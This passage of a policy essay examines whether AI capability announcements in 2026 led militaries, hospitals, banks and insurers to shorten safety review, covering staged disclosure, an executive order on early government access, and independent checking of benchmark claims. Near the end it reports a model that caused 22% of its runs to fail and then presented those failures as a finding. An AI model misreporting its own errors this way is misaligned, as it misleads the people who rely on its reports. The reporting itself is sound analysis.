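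The delay shows that the memo had not created a routine 30-day path onto the portal. Nearly six months after Hegseth had told the department to remove such delays, Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI office, said that getting an authority to operate could still take up to two years, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. The delay alone does not show that the department tested ChatGPT thoroughly, since contracts and a shortage of computing power can also cause months of delay.

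Approval for classified networks does seem to have become faster. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) relays a Reuters report that approval times had fallen from 18 months or more to less than three months. This is the closest any of the cases comes to a measurement of review time before and after a policy change. But the report links the faster approvals to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, not to a new capability. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon banned its products and needed other suppliers.

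The shorter approval also applied to companies, and approving a company does not put a particular model into use. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon cleared eight firms for its secret and most highly classified networks. It did not say when their models would be available, and some of the firms had yet to finalise their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

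### What testing remained

ChatGPT and Grok had to pass security checks before joining the portal. A former defence official told Nextgov the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might break in or the model might get out. Both products cleared Impact Level 5, the department's standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

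The department also limited how people could use the tools. Officials from the Pentagon and OpenAI said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, and the Navy forbids users to enter personal or health information. A mistake in a travel form or a draft logistics plan is less dangerous than one in choosing a target, so a lighter review could be reasonable.

These checks establish whether a model is safe to connect to a network, not whether it gives correct answers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the department should speed up the security approval, because a model may be obsolete before the paperwork is finished, but should never relax separate tests of whether the model does what the vendor claims. Kane and Chaudhry are policy researchers, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

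They say the department lacks the people to run those separate tests and relies on benchmarks from vendors. Its office for developing responsible AI had begun to build clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. In May 2025, eight months before the AI memo, Hegseth had cut the staff of the independent test office by about half, and that office later dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Because the cut came before the memo, the 30-day target cannot explain all of the weakness in testing.

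The same shortage of testers could slow deployment as well as weaken review, and a memo removing a test requirement would not provide more engineers with security clearances. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which none of the department's decision-makers reported getting an authority to operate in under six months. They also write that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

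The department is now trying to save time by automating some of the paperwork. GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes a trial in which AI agents do compliance tasks that currently require people to write long documents. Review will become faster and better if the agents free reviewers to run more tests. But if the agents produce documents that nobody reads, review will become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described.

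President Trump demanded both speed and testing in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. It also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for it. The memorandum does not require agencies to deploy new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry attribute that order to the president, but the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth.

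Congress has asked for more evaluation too. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the defence act for the 2026 financial year required a committee of senior officials to form policy on evaluating AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that, as of August, the department had not set up that committee, a planned testing sandbox or an evaluation team, although all three deadlines had passed. Officials were thus late in carrying out both orders, but they acted more quickly on the one to deploy AI than on the one to evaluate it.

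There is no good evidence yet that the 30-day rule has caused harm. In the best-known military use of a language model, the department used Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, in choosing targets during the 2026 war with Iran. Claude was already one of the department's tools and had not been rushed in under the rule. Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time in a 2024 evaluation, compared with 84% for human analysts, and nobody has published a newer comparison. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence on the American strike that killed children at an Iranian school points mainly to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

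Waiting also delays any time the tools could save. According to Military Times, the department told Congress that nine Army writers had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, work that traditionally took a much larger staff six to nine months. The figure comes from the organisation promoting the tool, but even a fraction of that saving would be an ordinary reason to deploy quickly.

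The Barrier Removal Board's records would tell us more about review than any launch date, because they would show which tests the board waived, for which systems, and whether those systems later failed. If the board mostly waived duplicate forms, Hegseth's fierce language had little effect on safety. The military would be a much stronger example of announcements weakening review if the board waived accuracy tests for systems that advise commanders.

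### Legal information after Anthropic's plug-in

The legal-information companies had a much more direct commercial reason to hurry. Anthropic released its legal plug-in on 30 January 2026, and these companies' shares plunged on 3 February. Three weeks later, on 24 February, integrations connecting Anthropic's tools with other companies' legal products were announced.

The order of events fits the claim, since a developer showed a new capability, investors were alarmed, and the companies responded within a month. But the companies may have been negotiating or building the integrations since the previous year, when Thomson Reuters was already spending heavily on generative AI. Only the launch dates the companies had planned before the plug-in came out would show whether it led them to launch the integrations sooner.

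An integration is also quicker to build than a new AI system because it connects an existing model to an existing database, but it still needs testing. Reviewers should check that the model does not invent cases or misstate what a judgment says, that it detects when a later court has overturned a ruling, and that one client's documents never appear in another client's answers. Some of these faults arise only when the model and database are used together, so earlier tests of each alone would miss them.

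There is no public record of whether the companies ran such tests, or for how long. They may have put the integrations through the same checks as any other product. The case therefore supports the second link well and the third weakly, and it offers no evidence on the fourth.

### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

American hospitals reviewed some AI systems poorly long before ChatGPT. The best-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic records systems, supplied it to hospitals that already used its software, and hundreds adopted it.

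Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the program would have raised the alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, and about seven out of eight alerts would have been false.

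The program was also much less accurate overall than Epic had told customers. A standard measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63. A hospital could have found this by running the program on its past records, without exposing any patients to it.

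Hospitals may have thought a separate test unnecessary because the program came from a supplier they knew and fitted into software they already had. Nothing suggests that a dramatic announcement made them hurry. If a review of an AI system in 2026 is thin, the latest announcement may therefore not be the cause, since reviews may have been just as thin before it.

Local testing is now common but far from universal. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthier finances, belonged to larger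 groups or built their own models.

Chang and colleagues found that hospitals checked more of their predictive models in 2024 than in 2023. Neither survey covers chatbots that summarise notes or suggest a diagnosis. Hospitals may not have a test ready for these chatbots, since there is no single correct summary to compare theirs with.

If announcements push all hospitals to adopt AI at the same speed, rich hospitals can hire more testers, while poor ones have to choose between waiting and skipping the test. Review could then improve on average while getting worse at the poorest hospitals. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same hospitals over time and report the results separately by income.

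### Banks kept validating without a specific rule

Large American banks have the most formal review of any deployer covered here. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on *model risk*, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The central part of the guidance is *independent validation*, in which people who did not build the model and have no stake in its success look for flaws in it.

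Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Validators first examined whether the model's design and assumptions suited its purpose. They then arranged continuing checks that it still worked as the bank's customers and markets changed. Finally, they compared its predictions with what happened. A bank that bought a model from a vendor still had to validate it, even if the vendor kept how it worked secret.

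Suppose a bank buys a language model to sort customers' complaints, and the department that wants it has promised to launch in June. In May, the validators test it on 1,000 complaints that staff have already sorted and find that it misses one in five reports of fraud. SR 11-7 said that validators needed enough authority within the bank for others to act on such a finding. With that authority, they can restrict the model to minor complaints or refuse it, whatever the department has promised. This protects against the third way of cutting review, in which the tests go ahead but nobody can stop the launch.

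In April 2026, new guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 and did not cover generative or agentic AI. An agentic system carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading a complaint, looking up the account and issuing a refund. If banks validated models only because SR 11-7 called for it, they could now let the newest systems through with less scrutiny. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks, and several had aimed products at finance.

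Bank of America and Goldman Sachs nevertheless reportedly validated such models by default. One explanation is that a bank with hundreds of trained validators finds it easier to send them another model than to decide which ones are exempt. Validators also share professional standards, a source of what DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure. Leaving these models out of the guidance also did not protect banks from the consequences of a failure. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices, customers can sue, and the next version of the guidance may cover these models.

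This is the clearest case of review continuing without a specific rule, but it supports only limited conclusions. Two of the country's largest banks are a poor guide to small ones, which may have only one or two people to check all their models. The reports cover which models the banks validate, not how long validation takes, so a bank could still validate every model but in half the usual time. The guidance had also been in force for 15 years, and habits formed over that time may take more than a few months to fade.

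The banks also had much to lose from a failure, and their review teams did not depend on the department that was in a hurry. The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator worked for the company that wanted it approved, and many said they felt undue pressure. Bank validators also work for the banks whose models they check, so employment alone cannot explain the difference. It may matter more whether someone outside the project sets the reviewers' pay, hears their objections and backs them when they refuse approval.

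## Can staged disclosure reduce the pressure?

Staged disclosure can give a deployer more time for safety review if the deployer gets the system early and nobody is yet pressing it to launch. The main staged releases of 2026 rarely met both conditions. Developers publicly announced a new capability, then gave early access to governments and a limited group of companies. Most deployers therefore faced pressure to launch before they could test the system.

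### Information and access

*Staged disclosure* means giving some parties information about a capability, or access to it, before others. A developer can stage only access, by announcing a model publicly but letting only 40 companies use it. It can also stage only information, by privately telling hospitals in March about a diagnostic model that nobody can use until May.

Early information gives a deployer time to prepare. A hospital can collect test cases, reserve its reviewers' time and negotiate the contract before the model is released. With early access to the model, it can also run the tests. If early users don't announce their adoption, other hospitals have nothing to copy, so imitation starts later. If early users publish their test results on release day, a mistaken informational cascade becomes less likely.

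Staging can also add to the pressure. A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. Customers without access may compete to get it, and a bank that has lobbied for access for three months may be reluctant to spend two more months on testing. Rival developers may hurry to show that they have something similar. Partial information is also risky, because people who know only that something alarming has happened will guess at the rest.

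### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. On 14 February 2019 it announced results from a version with about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

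Researchers used the delay to study misuse and to build detectors for machine-written text. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. In August, two recent master's graduates in computer science published their own model of the same size, so withholding OpenAI's model did not keep the capability from becoming public. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that its caution had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

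The staged release of GPT-2 is weak evidence about how staged disclosure affects deployers. OpenAI was trying to limit misuse, and few organisations had a practical use for the model, so hospitals and banks were not waiting to launch it.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public. According to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), it gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to launch partners such as Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. S&P Global (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in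 the initial group.

On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury. They had summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others, at short notice, though many were already in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Anthropic had discussed the model with officials before the release, which probably helped them respond so quickly.

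Officials told the executives to take Mythos seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but did not mention any specific threat to banks. Within the week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model internally, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

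Banks elsewhere waited much longer. In mid-April, some European regulators and executives said they had not been kept informed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. An executive at one large bank said it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true and that the bank was asking to look at the model. S&P Global's source said eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May. At the end of May, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said British banks had not yet arranged access either.

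Smaller American banks had reason to worry too. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access. On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

We would expect this competition for access if scarcity makes a system more attractive. But the banks without access also had a security reason to want it. Anthropic had warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, and a bank that could not run Mythos could not find out which of its own weaknesses such a model would expose. Outside testers have examined Mythos, but a bank could not learn about its own software from their results.

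There is also a hint of rivalry between developers. In the week after the bank meeting, OpenAI announced that it was sharing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, with a limited number of vetted organisations. OpenAI had almost certainly started work on the model before Anthropic's announcement, so the dates alone do not show that the company hurried.

### Pressure to defend and pressure to deploy

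Anthropic's announcement pressured banks to strengthen their defences, and officials also pressured them to use a particular AI system. A bank can strengthen its defences without using that system. S&P Global reported that the Dutch bank ING, for example, worked with suppliers in the Glasswing group, examined the software it gets from other companies, and looked for ways to fix flaws sooner after finding them.

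Much of the public alarm in 2026 was about cyber defence. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter calling on companies to make it "an immediate leadership priority", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A company could act on the letter without deploying AI, by installing overdue updates and strengthening its passwords. The letter is therefore poor evidence of pressure to deploy AI, even though both developers offer AI tools for cyber defence.

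The two pressures can merge, however. Thomas Vartanian, who heads a centre on financial technology and cybersecurity, told Kutler and Weldon that banks would have to determine whether taking sufficient care legally required them to use Mythos or something similar. If so, a bank that waits could be liable after an attack. Executives also mentioned defence and productivity together. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, said the bank was working with Mythos and looking for places to make continuous improvements in its infrastructure.

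Pressure to defend can also shorten the testing of software patches. Mark McCreary, a lawyer and security officer quoted by Kutler and Weldon, advises companies to install patches faster because their vendors are issuing more of them. Companies test patches first because a bad one can do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bank that cuts its patch testing from ten days to one accepts more of that risk to close a dangerous flaw sooner. That may well be a good trade, but anyone who looked only at reviews of AI systems would miss this effect of AI announcements on safety.

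### Did the banks review Mythos before testing it?

No public report says whether the banks' tests of Mythos went through their normal review. The banks declined to comment to Bloomberg or did not immediately respond. Two of them, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, reportedly validate generative AI by default, but those reports describe their general practice, not the Mythos tests.

A few days could be enough to approve a trial on an isolated copy of a bank's software, and that trial might be the first stage of a proper review. Using a model to find software flaws would need less validation than using one to decide who gets a loan, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon but does not turn away a customer.

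But a few days would be very little time to approve Mythos for use on live systems. The model could disrupt them, and a list of a bank's unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to a thief. We would need to know whether the banks tested copies of their systems, who could see the results, and whether anyone outside the project had to approve the tests before they began.

The Federal Reserve supervises these banks, and its chair was at the meeting where officials encouraged them to use the model, so a reviewer who wanted another month would have been resisting advice from the bank's own supervisor. This is coercive pressure of the kind DiMaggio and Powell described, which makes the episode good evidence for the first three links of the chain: a developer announced a capability, officials changed what they expected of banks, and several banks began using the system within days. Whether the banks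 shortened their reviews, the fourth link, remains unknown.

Waiting was also unusually risky in this case. While delaying a system that sorts complaints only slows a bank's answers to customers, security flaws stay open until the bank has a system to find them. Even a careful reviewer might therefore have approved a quick trial.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it works:

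1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

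Public release would normally come after the partners get access. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14. Trump declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks before the order because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

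The government soon went well beyond the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, and in response Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A company that had rushed Fable 5 into service would have lost it for nearly three weeks.

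OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a more orderly way. On 26 June, it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI launched the model publicly 13 days later, on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

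The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but the dates support its argument, and Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, notes that the order itself contains no penalty for a developer that refuses.

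*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 13 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither of those terms clearly. It would not cover an open model like DeepSeek's R1, which spread quickly through Chinese hospitals. It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner. Companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

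Hayes and colleagues expect the review window to change little for most deployers, because their competitors wait too. The exception is a deployer whose competitor becomes a trusted partner. They advise companies to seek early access if they can, which is sensible for each company but could intensify the competition for places. The order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which could ease the worry that Bowman described.

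Government review might also make deployers less careful. Lisa Falzone, president of a security company, told TechTarget that a federal review could become a "trust signal" when companies choose a vendor. But the government's test measures what a model can do to computer systems, so it cannot replace a bank's own test of whether the model sorts complaints correctly.

### A review that needs 60 days

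Suppose an insurer needs 60 days to review a new model and feels bound to launch 30 days after the model's public release (day 0), the same interval as the US military's target. The insurer can review the model from the day it gets access until the launch deadline, so early access gives it more time.

| What happens | Insurer gets the model | Insurer must launch | Time for review | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
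| Everyone gets the model on release | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days | 30 days |
| The government gets it 30 days early | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days | 30 days |
| The insurer gets it 30 days early | Day −30 | Day 30 | 60 days | None |
| The insurer gets it 30 days early, but the developer announces it that day and the insurer's board counts from the announcement | Day −30 | Day 0 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Only a rival gets it early, and the rival launches 20 days before the public release. The insurer's board counts from that launch | Day 0 | Day 10 | 10 days | 50 days |

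Early access for the government gives the insurer no extra time. The board counts from the release, so if early access delays the release by 30 days, the insurer's deadline also moves by 30 days. Early access for the insurer closes the gap, as long as the board doesn't start counting sooner. If it does, staged access leaves the insurer worse off than if everyone had received the model on the same day.

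GPT-5.6's partners got the model 13 days before the public did. If an insurer with the same deadline had been one of them, it would have had 43 days to review the model, still 17 fewer than it needed.

Advance notice can help a little, even without access to the model. If the developer privately tells the insurer about the model a month before release, the insurer might finish 20 days' worth of preparation by then, such as collecting old claims for testing. It would then need only 40 more days, 10 more than it would have.

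The early version also has to be close to the final one. If the developer changes the model a week before release, the insurer may have to repeat its tests. Axios reported that officials encouraged developers to share models as near to release as possible, and deployers would benefit from the same practice.

Early access reduces pressure only if the deployer uses the extra time for more testing. An insurer with 30 days of early access could instead do the same rushed 30-day review and launch on the day of the public announcement, ahead of everyone else. Its rivals might then bring their own launches forward.

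### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Developers can also release information about a discovery in stages without giving anyone access to the system behind it. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On 2 December, the government announced that American companies had made such discoveries. On 5 December, the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

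The news had already alarmed investors. Cryptocurrencies had lost about $200 billion in value in 24 hours earlier that week, according to *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026). Bitcoin had been falling since early September, so the December warning cannot explain its whole decline. The joint statement calmed the market only briefly. Bitcoin rose about 3% but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

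Part of the problem was that officials and people they had briefed gave different impressions. On 2 December, three agencies said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. That night Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, called the findings a "big deal" after a briefing. In a post he later deleted, he suggested that they were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. Investors without the details could not tell which account to believe.

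The companies had a good reason to withhold their methods, which would have helped attackers, but that reason didn't apply to their reassurances, which revealed no methods. If the companies and the government had published the same reassurances together on 2 December, rumours would have been less likely. Staged disclosure seems to work better when people learn from the first public message who needs to act, how soon, and what is not at risk.

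The main pressure here was to replace old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Organisations that follow them will have less time to test the replacement on each of their systems. Like the pressure on banks to patch faster, this could weaken safety checks even if no organisation deploys more AI.

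Sabin warns that repeated scares could also make people ignore a serious warning. In October, the discovery of bugs in the programming language PHP raised fears that much of the internet would go offline, but the bugs proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. A deployer that has seen several such scares might respond more calmly to the next capability announcement, whether or not calm is justified.

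### What software vulnerabilities can teach

Security researchers already use a form of staged disclosure called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program privately tells the company that makes it, then publishes the details once the company has written a patch or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If all goes well, users can already install the patch when they learn about the flaw.

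Project Glasswing resembled this process because its members used Mythos to look for flaws in software they maintained. But the fit is imperfect, because Mythos found thousands of serious flaws very quickly. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions had nothing built to handle that many. A spokesperson for the European Union's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global that existing approaches to disclosure and patching could become "structurally inadequate". The process suits the cryptographic weaknesses even less, because no single company can fix them. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace those methods, so the public needs to hear about the problem before there is a complete fix.

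The comparison with reporting software flaws is weakest for the ordinary systems that hospitals and insurers deploy. One company can fix a flaw for all its users, but each hospital has to test a diagnostic model on its own patients and records. A researcher reporting a flaw usually needs to tell one company, while a developer would have to tell thousands of hospitals about a new model, and the news would probably leak. Early notice of a flaw helps protect all the program's users, whereas early access to a new model may help one insurer take customers from another. The developer that decides who gets access first is also trying to sell the model.

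The common date could still be useful. Suppose a developer gives the same confidential early access to every insurer that wants it, under contracts that forbid them to announce or launch before day 30. In the earlier example of two insurers, skipping review was more profitable only because it let an insurer launch sooner. A common launch date removes that advantage, so an insurer that reviews its system earns £5 million and one that skips the review earns £3 million.

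The date would have to leave enough time for the slowest careful reviewer, and insurers that agreed on it among themselves might face objections from competition authorities. The restriction would also fail if another developer offered a similar model without it, because an insurer could then launch first by switching suppliers.

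## Can independent checking of capability claims reduce the pressure?

Independent checking can reduce the pressure that exaggerated announcements create. It does much less to reduce the pressure from true ones, and may lead some organisations to deploy sooner by making those announcements more convincing. In *claim verification*, someone other than the developer making a capability claim checks it. Like staged disclosure, it acts early in the chain, while investors, boards and officials are still deciding what to expect.

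### What a deployer needs to know

Suppose a developer announces that its model correctly summarised 95% of the patient records in a public test. A hospital that wants to use the model for discharge letters needs to know three things:

- whether the result is real, which a tester can find out by running the same test again
- whether it carries over to the hospital's own work, which takes a test on the hospital's records, with their local abbreviations and scanned forms
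- whether the model is safe to use there, which depends on what the errors are and whether anyone catches them

Even if a model got 95% of a hospital's letters right, it could be dangerous if the other 5% contained wrong doses and tired doctors signed them unread. An outside tester can confirm the model's announced result without any information from the hospital. To learn how often the model makes mistakes there, how serious they are, and whether doctors catch them, the tester needs the hospital's records and help from its staff.

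Most announcements address only whether the model achieved a certain result. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, Astra took about 47% less time per task. A hospital could not tell from these figures how well Astra would work with the hospital's records system.

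Developers also choose what to compare their models with. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI mostly compared Astra with its own previous model, while Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere, but when the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ran both new models through the same tests, Fable 5.1 came first on the evaluator's top two indices. A manager who had seen only OpenAI's charts might have felt more pressure to switch to Astra than the independent results justified.

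### How often developers are the only source

Most published scores have been reported by only one party, usually someone other than the developer. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

| Type of benchmark | Share of results reported only by the developer |
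|---|---|
| Agentic (carrying out a series of steps) | 15.1% |
| General | 12.5% |
| Safety | 0.8% |

Developers are thus most often the only source of scores on agentic benchmarks, which resemble the work that many deployers want to automate. The figures also cover results accumulated over time, not just those available on the day of an announcement. Outside testers may need weeks to publish their results, so the developer's scores could be the only ones available when a board first reads the news.

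Rechecking a capability claim often produces a different score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the gap exceeded the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. These cases may not be typical, since testers may prefer to recheck scores they doubt. Different test settings can also produce different scores without anyone making a mistake.

Outsiders often cannot tell which explanation is right, because the reports leave out the settings. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 combinations that both a developer and an outside tester had reported. On average, the outside testers gave 16.6% of the basic information needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none.

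The benchmark itself may also be faulty, in which case rerunning it can confirm a score that means little. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. It didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

### Tied on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

An accurate benchmark result may not predict how well a model will do a particular deployer's work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

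Each score is the share of items on a marking list that the model satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of an earlier round with older models, that a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% does not mean that the model can do 65% of the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that earlier round if an employee had submitted it.

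One mistake from the earlier round shows why an average score is a poor guide to safety. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a hospital or a bank, a system that presents its own error as a discovery could do more damage than one that stops.

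Epoch's results describe work at Epoch, and the models might rank differently for other employers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could both trust these results and sensibly choose different models.

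Tests on real work can also keep people from reading too much into a good benchmark score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents completed freelance projects at least as well as the professional a client had paid. Claude Fable 5 did so in 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 in 6.3%. When the test first came out, the best agent completed 2.5% to that standard, so a manager could reasonably conclude that most such work still needs a person but that this is changing fast.

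### From computer-checked proofs to a social media post

Some capability claims are easy to check. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model solved. Anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes, without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the problem the developer says it solved.

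Taylor, who runs a company developing AI with verifiable results, points out that engineering, biotechnology and defence have nothing comparable. Most deployers don't either. For example, no program can prove that a discharge letter includes everything important, and a model that can prove theorems may still write bad discharge letters.

Proofs in ordinary language need human graders, as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, after three former medallists it had recruited graded the answers. DeepMind waited until 21 July and had the Olympiad's coordinators grade its model's answers.

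The companies disagreed about how long the organisers had asked them to wait. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had respected a request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. OpenAI said the organisers had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Both scores stood, and OpenAI published its proofs. But OpenAI got the first headlines after skipping official grading, which gives developers a reason not to wait for a check.

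Official grading also had limits. The Olympiad's president said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether anyone had helped the models. A business that wants to use such a model would need to know both to estimate what similar results would cost.

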